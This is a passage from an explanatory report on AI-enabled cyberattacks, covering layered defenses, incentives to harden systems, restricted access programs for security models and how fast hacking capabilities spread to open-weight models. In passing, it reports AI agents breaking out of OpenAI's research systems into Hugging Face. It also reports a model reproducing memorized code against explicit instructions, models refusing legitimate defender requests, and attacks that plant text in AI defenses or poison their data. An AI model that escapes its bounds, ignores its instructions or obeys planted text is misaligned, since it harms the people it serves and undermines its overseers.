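
After a successful attack, staff can run the pumps by hand, bring in spare controllers and distribute bottled water, and they can do this faster if they have practiced. A town with two days of clean water in its tanks can lose its treatment plant for a day without running out, as long as somebody notices the problem before contaminated water reaches the tanks. A compensation scheme can spread the remaining cost.

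Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction and recommend staged release themselves, so their framework does not prove that hardening deserves priority. It does show that a debate about access leaves out a lot, because everything the town can do comes after access limits have stopped working.

### What each layer does against a strong model

**Fewer flaws in new code.** Programmers can avoid some flaws by using a memory-safe programming language, such as Rust. These languages block reads and writes outside the memory that a program may use, which prevents the buffer overflows described earlier. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.

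These methods hold up well even against a strong model, which cannot exploit a flaw that does not exist. But a memory-safe language prevents only certain kinds of mistakes, and a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A login program can meet its specification and still admit a thief with a stolen password. Murphy and Stone think it may be realistic for some well-equipped companies to verify all their software, but not for most. Experts cited by CSIS also warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10 percent of the time.

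**Finding and fixing old flaws.** Most organizations will depend on old code for years, and even careful review misses flaws. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Niels Provos (2026) recalls that he reviewed a piece of code, added it to OpenBSD in November 1998 and forgot about it. Mythos Preview later found a 27-year-old flaw in that code, a faulty comparison between two numbers.

Defenders with a good model can find such flaws before attackers do, but the fix protects only the machines that receive it. A water treatment plant can't just install an update overnight, according to the trade publication ITOps Times. Staff have to test it, coordinate with the people who run connected systems and plan for downtime, because a bad update could disrupt the water supply. While they test it, an attacker with a strong model can study the fix and build an exploit, so finding and fixing flaws loses much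 of its value in the kinds of places that most need protection.

**Separation and least privilege.** Barriers inside a network limit how far an intruder can get. Least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access they need, limits what an intruder can do with a stolen account. *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Raghavan, Schneier on Security, 2026) recommends such barriers above all for equipment that nobody can update, such as an industrial controller, which would sit behind a restrictive and constantly updated firewall.

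A strong model may find a flaw in the firewall too, but that is one more flaw it has to find and exploit. Some barriers do not depend on flawless software. For example, a utility can send pump readings to its office network through hardware that carries data in only one direction, and an intruder on that network cannot reverse the flow with code.

**Detection.** On a real network, unlike in the undefended simulations that Mythos Preview took over, defenders can stop an attack if they respond to an alarm in time. AI can help by sorting alerts, spotting unusual activity and blocking some attacks automatically, although CSIS notes that the strongest results so far come from controlled tests and pilot projects. Attackers can also target the AI defenses themselves, by planting text that tricks the system into revealing data or acting against its owner, or by corrupting the data from which it learns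 what normal activity looks like.

Speed is another difficulty. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that attackers can compress their work into fewer, faster steps, while defenders have to check alerts and coordinate a response across several teams. A utility with nobody on duty at night may gain little from an alarm unless the system can also isolate the affected machine automatically.

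**Recovery.** Recovery depends less on the attacker's skill than the other layers of defense do. No model can encrypt a backup on a disconnected disk, and staff who have practiced running the pumps by hand can do so however the intruder got in. But recovery cannot retrieve stolen data or undo an injury.

Code without the targeted flaw, physical barriers, and disconnected backups will probably hold up best against strong models because they do not require defenders to be faster than attackers. Patching and detection are still necessary, but better models make both harder to do in time.

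### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose an attacker has to get through five layers, each of which fails 20 percent of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance that all five fail is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, about 1 in 3,000. If a better model raises each layer's failure rate to 50 percent, the chance becomes 0.5^5, or about 0.031, roughly 98 times as high. Each layer is only 2.5 times as likely to fail, but the increase compounds across all five. If attackers tried this once at each of 1,000 utilities, the expected number of complete breaches would rise from about 0.3 to about 31.

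Because the failure rates are multiplied together, small reductions in each also have a large combined effect. If defenders brought each rate back down from 50 to 40 percent, they would cut the chance of a complete breach by about two-thirds.

All of this assumes that the layers fail independently, but real layers often share a weakness. The same administrator account may control the firewall, the monitoring system and the backups, or one company may have supplied all three. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a shared flaw that defeats every layer. If each of five layers otherwise fails independently 20 percent of the time, the chance of a complete breach is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 0.10.

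| Layers | Failure rate of each | Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | none | 4% |
| 5 | 20% | none | 0.03% |
| 5 | 50% | none | 3.1% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 10.03% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | 10.00% |
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 1.03% |

Doubling the number of layers from five to ten does little while the shared flaw remains, but making that flaw ten times less likely cuts the risk by about 90%. Two independent layers are safer than ten that share the flaw, so a utility with a limited budget should probably separate the accounts that control its existing protections before buying more.

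A strong model can make layers less independent even when they share no flaw, because one attacker may now be good at several steps. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could join separate flaws into a complete attack. Suppose a system has five layers. Half of all attackers have a weak model that gets through each layer 20 percent of the time, and half have a strong one that gets through each layer 50 percent of the time. Using the average rate of 35 percent, a planner would estimate the chance of a complete breach at 0.35^5, or about 0.5 percent. The correct figure is the average of 0.2^5 and 0.5^5, or about 1.6 percent, which is three times as high. Layers that resist a strong model for different reasons, such as a firewall and a disconnected backup, reduce this problem.

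### Why owners have not done it already

Schneier and Raghavan call separation and least privilege "bog-standard security ideas". The most awkward fact for supporters of hardening is that experts have given much of this advice for decades and many system owners have not followed it.

Murphy and Stone call the owners who have fallen behind "trailing-edge organizations". They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Such companies tend to spend much more after an attack than before one. Murphy and Stone think this may reflect a reasonable bet, since attackers had too few skilled people to go after everyone. Much of the harm from an attack also falls on customers rather than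 the company.

Suppose a company can buy a protection that costs $100,000 a year and reduces its annual chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points. An attack would do $5 million of harm, but the company would bear only $500,000 of it. The protection saves society an expected $500,000 a year but saves the company only $50,000, so the company does not buy it. If AI made attacks so common that the same protection reduced the chance by 30 points, the company would save $150,000 and would have a reason to buy it. Murphy and Stone expect more investment of this kind, but probably only after these organizations have suffered substantial damage.

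Governments could change the calculation sooner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarizes a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts, where participants suggested legal liability, insurance, standards for government purchases, and sharing costs between government and industry. Several thought liability has led to real improvements in security where it already exists. In the example above, a company that had to pay for half of the total harm would save $250,000 a year and buy the protection.

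Liability gives software makers more reason to write better code, and operators more reason to separate their networks and practice recovery. The think tank CNAS (2025) has asked for clearer federal rules on reasonable care and liability for cyber harms from frontier AI. If such rules made AI developers pay for attacks that used their models, developers would have a reason to restrict access, which would work against the wide availability Saxe hopes for.

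Minimum standards are more predictable than lawsuits. CSIS wants the federal government to set baseline security requirements for the software it buys and apply them to its contractors, starting six months after it settles the criteria. A vendor that improves a product for the government may well sell the improved version to everyone else. CSIS also wants Congress to require organizations to find and fix their vulnerabilities, or at least give them strong incentives to.

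Liability and standards won't help much if the owner has no money. A small town's water utility that loses a lawsuit has to recover the damages from its customers. For such owners, subsidies and outside experts matter more than penalties. CSIS suggests that small businesses can also gain protection by moving their data to large cloud providers, whose security is much better than their own. That is good advice for each business, but thousands of businesses that share a provider could be exposed to the same flaw.

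Equipment that cannot be updated is harder to protect, since incentives cannot get a fix from a manufacturer that has closed. Owners can put barriers around it and prepare to work without it, but they eventually have to replace it. Schneier and Raghavan expect defense to win in the end, but warn that a few years of constant hacks may come first.

The remaining objection is that governments may be unable to organize all this. Hardening a country requires a government to reach thousands of system owners, whereas restricting access involves a fairly small number of developers. CSIS notes that the United States divides its critical infrastructure into 16 sectors under a patchwork of rules, with no single agency in charge. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree that this is a problem. They think restriction tempts politicians partly because the executive can impose it alone, while hardening needs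 legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the federal government handles badly. They answer that the country needs to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, for this technology and later ones. That may be right, but it does little for a utility that criminals attack in the meantime. The National Academies expect long-term security to depend more on resilience than on restricting access, but they also think limits on leading models and chips may give defenders some time to adapt.

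## The case for restricting access only long enough to prepare

Some writers expect access limits to fail eventually but want them anyway, because even a short delay gives defenders time to prepare. Helen Toner made this case in 2025 in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could soon help people attack infrastructure or release new diseases, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she rejects their conclusion that governments should try to keep such AI from malicious people indefinitely.

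### Why a fixed capability gets harder to control

Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target is whichever models are most advanced at the time. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid.

Training the most advanced model gets more expensive over time, so only a few organizations can do it and governments can watch them. But once someone has reached a given ability, matching it gets much cheaper as chips improve and developers learn to train more efficiently. Toner says something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

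Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reach when it is new, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. A group with $1 million could train its own version after about 4.2 years, and a group with $100,000 after about 6.3. A government trying to restrict the capability would have to watch a handful of companies at first, then everyone who could spend $1 million on computing, and later everyone who could spend $100,000. If chip controls doubled the cost for unauthorized groups, they would delay each group by only about seven and a half months, which is how long the cost takes to halve. These estimates assume that nobody publishes or steals a model first.

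Toner compares the problem to controlling uranium if bombs needed less of it every year. Inspectors could begin by tracking enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on more people and still miss more of the dangerous ones. She expects permanent restriction of AI to become more invasive and less effective for the same reason.

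Her argument allows for some controls. She thinks chip export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but could realistically limit how many organizations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. She also sets aside the risk that AI systems escape human control, because she is less confident that society could adapt to that.

One objection is that the frontier matters for misuse too, because defenders with the best model can protect themselves against attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this can work in some cases. But defenders have to use the better model before it protects them.

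### The adaptation buffer

Toner instead proposes preparing during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's appearance in the most advanced models and its spread to everyone else. In that period, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping infrastructure operators rework their practices, building the newest capabilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not a cybersecurity expert and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

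Developers and governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying when the capability becomes widely available, and Toner supports limited nonproliferation for this purpose. Researchers can also lengthen it by getting better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that preparation starts earlier.

Suppose a closed model first builds a certain kind of exploit in July, and an open-weight model matches it the following March. If nobody predicted the capability, defenders have eight months to prepare. If testers predicted it in January, defenders have 14 months, or 18 if the open-weight developer also delays release by four months. The months before July are less useful because the closed model doesn't exist yet, so defenders can train staff and separate their networks but can't use the model to search for flaws.

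Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Infrastructure operators might also find it extremely hard to change their practices. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than clamping down on access.

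She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation privately favor something close to her own view, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. If so, much of the dispute is about how long restrictions should last. She reads Hendrycks and colleagues as an exception because they explicitly want to prevent proliferation indefinitely.

### Deciding which defenders get access

Defenders can do more with a buffer if they have the restricted models while it lasts. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* summarizes a framework that developers can use to decide who should get them. It has three approaches, which get stricter as the model gets more dangerous:

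- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available and encourages defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls who gets them and gives priority to selected defenders.
- **Deny by Default** is for the highest-risk capabilities, such as hacking skills on the level of a state. Only a few selected defenders get them.

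The developer first measures what the model can do. IAPS suggests a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state), with each model rated by its highest score in any area of cybersecurity. A model that scores 2 at detecting intrusions and 5 at building exploits is rated 5.

The developer then assesses each defender's maturity and criticality. A mature defender protects its own systems well and has the staff to use a new tool. A critical defender is one whose failure would hurt many other people. More dangerous models require more mature defenders, since attackers could steal access from a careless user. But some of the most critical organizations, such as water utilities, are among the least mature. For these, IAPS would rely on the companies that already supply and protect them.

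IAPS does not set exact boundaries between the approaches, so applying them takes judgment. For a large bank, a small hospital and a security researcher with no employer, the results might look like this:

| Defender | Promote Access | Manage Access | Deny by Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank | Free use | Few safeguards, with monitoring | Possible after strict vetting |
| Small hospital | Free use, with help | Mainly through a security provider | Benefits only from others' work |
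| Unaffiliated researcher | Free use | Test exploits after an identity check | Usually none |

The bank scores high on both measures. It has security specialists, regulators inspect it, and millions of people depend on its payments. Under Manage Access, it could use the model to search its own code for flaws and write working exploits to prove they are real, and then fix them. Under Deny by Default, it would compete for access against operating system makers, whose fixes protect many more people. Nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) reported that British financial institutions would soon get the model. The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks* attributes the sector's exposure partly to its mix of complex old infrastructure and modern platforms.

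Suppose a small hospital has two IT workers and many devices that nobody can update. With access to the model, it would get a long list of flaws it could not fix, and an attacker who stole a worker's password might get the model too. The hospital would do better to rely on a security company that uses the model to watch for intruders at 300 hospitals. The developer would then have to vet one company instead of 300 hospitals, although an attacker who broke into it might reach all 300.

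The researcher may be as skilled as anyone at the bank, but has no employer to supervise the work or answer for misuse. Manage Access would let the researcher build an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not get a detailed plan for attacking a named target. IAPS expects people like this to be among the first to lose access if a model becomes much more dangerous, because there are many of them and they are hard to oversee. Losing access would make it harder for them to examine open-source software that large companies neglect.

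### From Project Glasswing to verified access

Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default, with about 50 organizations. In June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new organizations are based in over 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organizations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked. It estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners.

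Partners could use Mythos Preview directly to find flaws, write fixes and simulate attacks on their own systems. They first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, but the announcement does not explain how Anthropic monitors their use of the model.

Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations and researchers would probably need access to the best tools. It also said no developer it knew of had safeguards good enough for a general release. About a week later, however, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, as the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. Access to Mythos 5, the version for security work, stayed limited to a small group of vetted partners.

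Anthropic has kept this division. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says that the two are the same model with different safeguards, and that anyone can use Fable but Mythos requires approval. The group that can get approval has grown. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans code, and announced plans to expand its Cyber Verification Program (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). The software directory TrustList lists that program and Claude Security as the ways to get the version released on November 9 for security work (*Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Organizations that do only general software work cannot get Mythos.

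By November 30, verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 through Amazon's cloud service for government, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). An account's owner or administrator applies on behalf of the team. Anthropic now calls the partnership that used Mythos Preview "our earlier limited-access program".

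### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI admitted a broader group from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gave specially tuned models to vetted security companies, other organizations and independent researchers. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents this as part of a plan for "democratizing" cyber defense.

In May 2026 the company added Daybreak, which builds on Trusted Access and aims to help developers write secure software from the start and repair it later (Turner, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*). CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's program but still carefully restricted.

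Many defenders still found that the models refused legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI responded with two levels of access, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for common defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and responding to intrusions. It removes the filters that screen security requests before they reach GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's general model. Daybreak Red is for advanced research and testing. It provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as building exploits.

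The access levels differ more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent. In one example from OpenAI, it agreed to write a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. Such a tool would be very useful to a thief, so it matters a great deal who gets Red access.

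Individuals and organizations can apply if their work is authorized. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors their use, limits what they may use the models for and makes them sign legal statements. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI warns that a model with fewer safeguards might do damage without being told to, and advises users to keep it away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

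By September 3, thousands of defenders at 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidies and support, with priority for water and power operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software. But it again began with a small group of vetted customers when it introduced the more capable GPT-6 Cyber in November.

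Both companies have therefore widened access by approving more people, but neither has dropped the approval requirement for its strongest security models. Each new model also starts a new period of restriction, so people without approval could always lack access to the newest capabilities, even if each capability is restricted only temporarily. They might wait indefinitely for a closed model that is as unrestricted as the one approved users get, and gain the capability only when another developer publishes it.

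### OpenAI's "Defender's Window"

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of its research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They combined previously unknown flaws with passwords that had leaked onto the internet. Greg Brockman, in *The Defender’s Window*, treats this as a preview of what ordinary attackers will be able to do within months. Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, argues roughly as follows:

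1. Most companies have serious security flaws that have gone unnoticed for years.
2. AI makes these flaws easier for both attackers and defenders to find.
3. OpenAI has limited its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders, but open-weight models are only a few months behind.
4. Defenders therefore have a short period in which to find and fix their flaws before attackers can exploit them at scale.

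He tells companies to give their security teams an AI agent immediately, start with internet-facing systems, work through the backlog of known flaws, and let the agent draft fixes for people to review. He also wants them to invest in older protections such as network isolation. He is more optimistic than Toner about the longer run, because he thinks AI could change the economics of security in defenders' favor by writing safer code and proving mathematically that software is secure.

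Brockman had GPT-5.6 Sol examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour, partly by moving the whole site to another provider. Many of the problems were probably not exploitable on their own. The example shows how little time some repairs now take, but a simple personal website is about the easiest case, and a hospital cannot move its patient records to another provider in an hour. Brockman used a publicly available model, so companies can do at least some of this work without special access. OpenAI sells the tools he recommends, though he tells readers to consider competitors too.

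The idea has support beyond OpenAI. In August the company published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that also describes a limited window for strengthening defenses. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face among the more than 150 signatories. However, signing a letter requires little of an organization, and several signatories sell AI or security products.

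### Access is not deployment

Some of the sharpest criticism of these programs comes from people who support differential access. In *Beyond Glasswing*, a Lawfare essay, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare restricting access to a pandemic lockdown. China kept COVID-19 out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and too few of its elderly were vaccinated, so many people died when the restrictions ended. They argue that the time gained by restricting access is likewise wasted if hospitals and utilities are no better protected at the end of it.

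They want governments to lead an effort in three stages. Officials would first decide which defenders need help most urgently. Developers, national laboratories and operators would then turn general models into tools for particular settings, such as water plants, and test them on simulated equipment. Finally, engineers would work with the operators to install the tools. As a precedent, they cite a federal program that is spending over $40 million on automated tools for finding and fixing flaws in hospital systems.

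*Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, makes related criticisms. Developers have concentrated on finding flaws, while operators of critical infrastructure struggle to fix them. The best models are also expensive, and by the memo's estimate Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Each approved organization is also another place where an attacker might steal access. Kraprayoon co-wrote both pieces, so they are not independent judgments, but some arithmetic makes the underlying problem easy to see.

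Suppose developers approve 60 percent of a country's hospitals to use a model, half of those connect it to their systems, and 40 percent of those fix the serious flaws it finds. Only 12 percent of the country's hospitals end up safer. Approving every hospital would raise the figure to 20 percent. If developers instead helped 80 percent of the connected hospitals fix their flaws, it would rise to 24 percent with no new approvals.

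The companies have responded to part of this criticism. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and it later announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. OpenAI works through firms that defenders already use, including Accenture and IBM, as described in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. It has also begun a pilot to train public agencies and water utilities and help them with repairs, working with an organization that shares threat information among state and local governments. These are the right kinds of measures, but they are mostly promises and resources. A subsidy pays for a utility's use of the model and may pay for training, but the utility still needs someone with time to act on the results.

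A critic quoted by CPO Magazine wants governments to pay for basics, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet, before they pay for AI. AI might also help with some of those basics. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected utilities free access and technical help, and it says teams used them to check their settings and test fixes while the water kept running.

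### Who decides which defenders come first

Critics outside the programs object that private companies are deciding who gets protected first. Schneier on Security raised this objection about Mythos Preview, and the selection rules partly support it. A town's water system will never affect 100 million people, so it could not have met the standard most Glasswing partners met. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the first group was also mostly big American firms. They concede that managed access divides defenders into those who have it and those who don't, and that it makes developers' claims harder for outsiders to check.

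Anthropic's choice is still defensible as a way to help many people quickly. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, whereas a hospital that finds a flaw in its own network usually helps only itself. But Anthropic's choice doesn't address weaknesses that exist only in individual hospitals' networks. Security providers can reach some of those hospitals if someone pays for the work.

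Governments, rather than companies, could decide who gets access. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want federal agencies to negotiate access for the defenders that matter most to national security, since officials have classified intelligence about threats and know which systems public services depend on. Elected governments are also more accountable than companies for such decisions. But governments can also take access away. Anthropic reported that a US export-control order in 2026 suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mythos 5 was then available only to vetted partners, so the order cut off the defenders the program was supposed to prioritize. The government later allowed Anthropic to restore access for some American organizations.

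## How long restriction delays the spread of capabilities

Restricting access to a capability delays its spread at most until other developers make the same capability available. Most of that delay is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed frontier model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Evaluators usually estimate the lag by testing a new open-weight model, finding an older closed model that did about as well on the same tasks, and counting the months between their releases. Most estimates in 2026 were between four and seven months, but they depend heavily on which skill the evaluators tested.

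### Estimates up to July 2026

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The best American model solved 20 to 80 percent more of the software and cyber tasks, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. That gap was large, but it doesn't directly show how many months behind DeepSeek was.

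*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, estimated how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what an unfamiliar program does. The easiest suited a technically minded beginner, and the hardest required ten years of experience. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found open-weight models to be 6 to 10 months behind.

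AISI also ran the models ten times each on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that Mythos Preview was the first to take over. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and which AISI did not count as a frontier model for hacking. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and because it couldn't tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

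CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used different tests and also put the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 past flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, CAISI gave partial credit for steps toward a full exploit. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available credit and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters so that blocked requests would not lower their scores.

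GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were older than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not use its estimate to predict how long open-weight developers would take to repeat those jumps.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave the first indication within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2. But it never ran arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts.

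### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights. Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026) gave their planned release date as the last Friday of the month, August 28, which is 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Later reports confirm an August release but not the exact day, so the gap could be up to three days longer.

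Whether 143 days is the lag for Mythos Preview's best-known skill depends on how good GLM-5.3 is. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They ran both models on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The success rates were 12 and 14 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

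The rates are lower than Mythos Preview's result on ExploitBench's own scoreboard, where it ran arbitrary code in 21 of 41 cases, but the difference may come from how successes are counted. A model that exploits a flaw once in ten tries gets full credit if the evaluator counts flaws, but only a tenth of the credit if the evaluator counts attempts.

Anthropic also tested models on 100 tasks drawn at random from a private benchmark in which a model must take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded on four and Mythos Preview on six, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero. So few successes are weak evidence, though they are consistent with the ExploitBench result.

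The US government's estimate of the lag roughly matches the release dates. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, and its parent agency, NIST, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before the end of August was the end of April, the month Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared.

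| Date in 2026 | Days since April 7 | What became available |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 0 | Mythos Preview, for approved partners only |
| June 16 | 70 | GLM-5.2 weights: step 11 of 32 on "The Last Ones" on average |
| July 27 (planned) | 111 | Kimi K3 weights: finishes "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, but runs no arbitrary code on ExploitBench |
| August 14 | 129 | GLM-5.3, for selected partners only |
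| August 28 (planned) | 143 | GLM-5.3 weights: builds exploits on ExploitBench about as often as Mythos Preview |

Mythos Preview's skills reached open-weight models at different times. It took about 111 days before an open-weight model could occasionally take over the simulated network, and another month before one matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits.

The count starts with the announcement, but Anthropic had been testing the model for some weeks before that, so the full lag was a little longer. It was still shorter than Anthropic had expected. In June the company thought many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and one developer published the weights of such a model less than three months later.

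### Longer attacks

GLM-5.3 does much worse when it has to carry out a whole intrusion. In October the security firm Irregular gave it 13 simulated attacks, drawn from real incidents, in which each stage depends on the one before. It completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. But GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in an earlier assessment, and another closed model scored 12 out of 12, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*.

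Irregular did not use identical scenarios for all the models, so the exact percentages are only roughly comparable, but the choice of scenarios probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 23 and 90 percent. Irregular also said that GLM-5.3 was following a progression it had already seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is near the start of that progression, it is roughly eight months behind the closed models on long attacks, though the comparison is too loose to support a more exact figure.

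A test by the evaluation company Vals, which Wired reported in November, found a much smaller gap. Vals built two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website, and in the other, it had to take over one company's network and use it to reach another's. The version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol for approved Daybreak users achieved about 81 percent of the goals, and a DeepSeek open-weight model achieved 73 percent, according to Mediafax's summary of the Wired report, *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*.

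DeepSeek's model lagged clearly behind OpenAI's on the harder network, where it achieved 21 of 31 goals (68 percent) to OpenAI's 27 (87 percent). The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall scores as averages of the two tests. If they are simple averages, DeepSeek's model scored about 78 percent on the easier network and OpenAI's about 75, so there was no measurable lag there. DeepSeek's model may be further behind OpenAI's best, because the comparison was with GPT-6 Sol and not with the specialized GPT-6 Cyber.

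### Why the figures differ

Small differences in skill grow over a long attack. If a model gets through each step 98 percent of the time and can't recover from a failure, it finishes a 32-step attack about 52 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it finishes about 19 percent of the time. Two models can therefore look almost equal on single tasks and very different on whole networks. Real models can sometimes recover from a failed step, which narrows the difference, but open-weight models still tend to look further behind in longer tests.

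Memorized code can also distort a comparison. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can look for what has changed, which is much easier than discovering a flaw nobody knows about. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so it is hard to say whether memorization makes the lag look longer or shorter.

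ExploitBench may have a related problem, because the software flaws it tests are already public. Developers trained GLM-5.3 after Mythos Preview, so its training data could have included more discussion of those flaws. If it did, the near tie on ExploitBench exaggerates how much GLM-5.3 has caught up.

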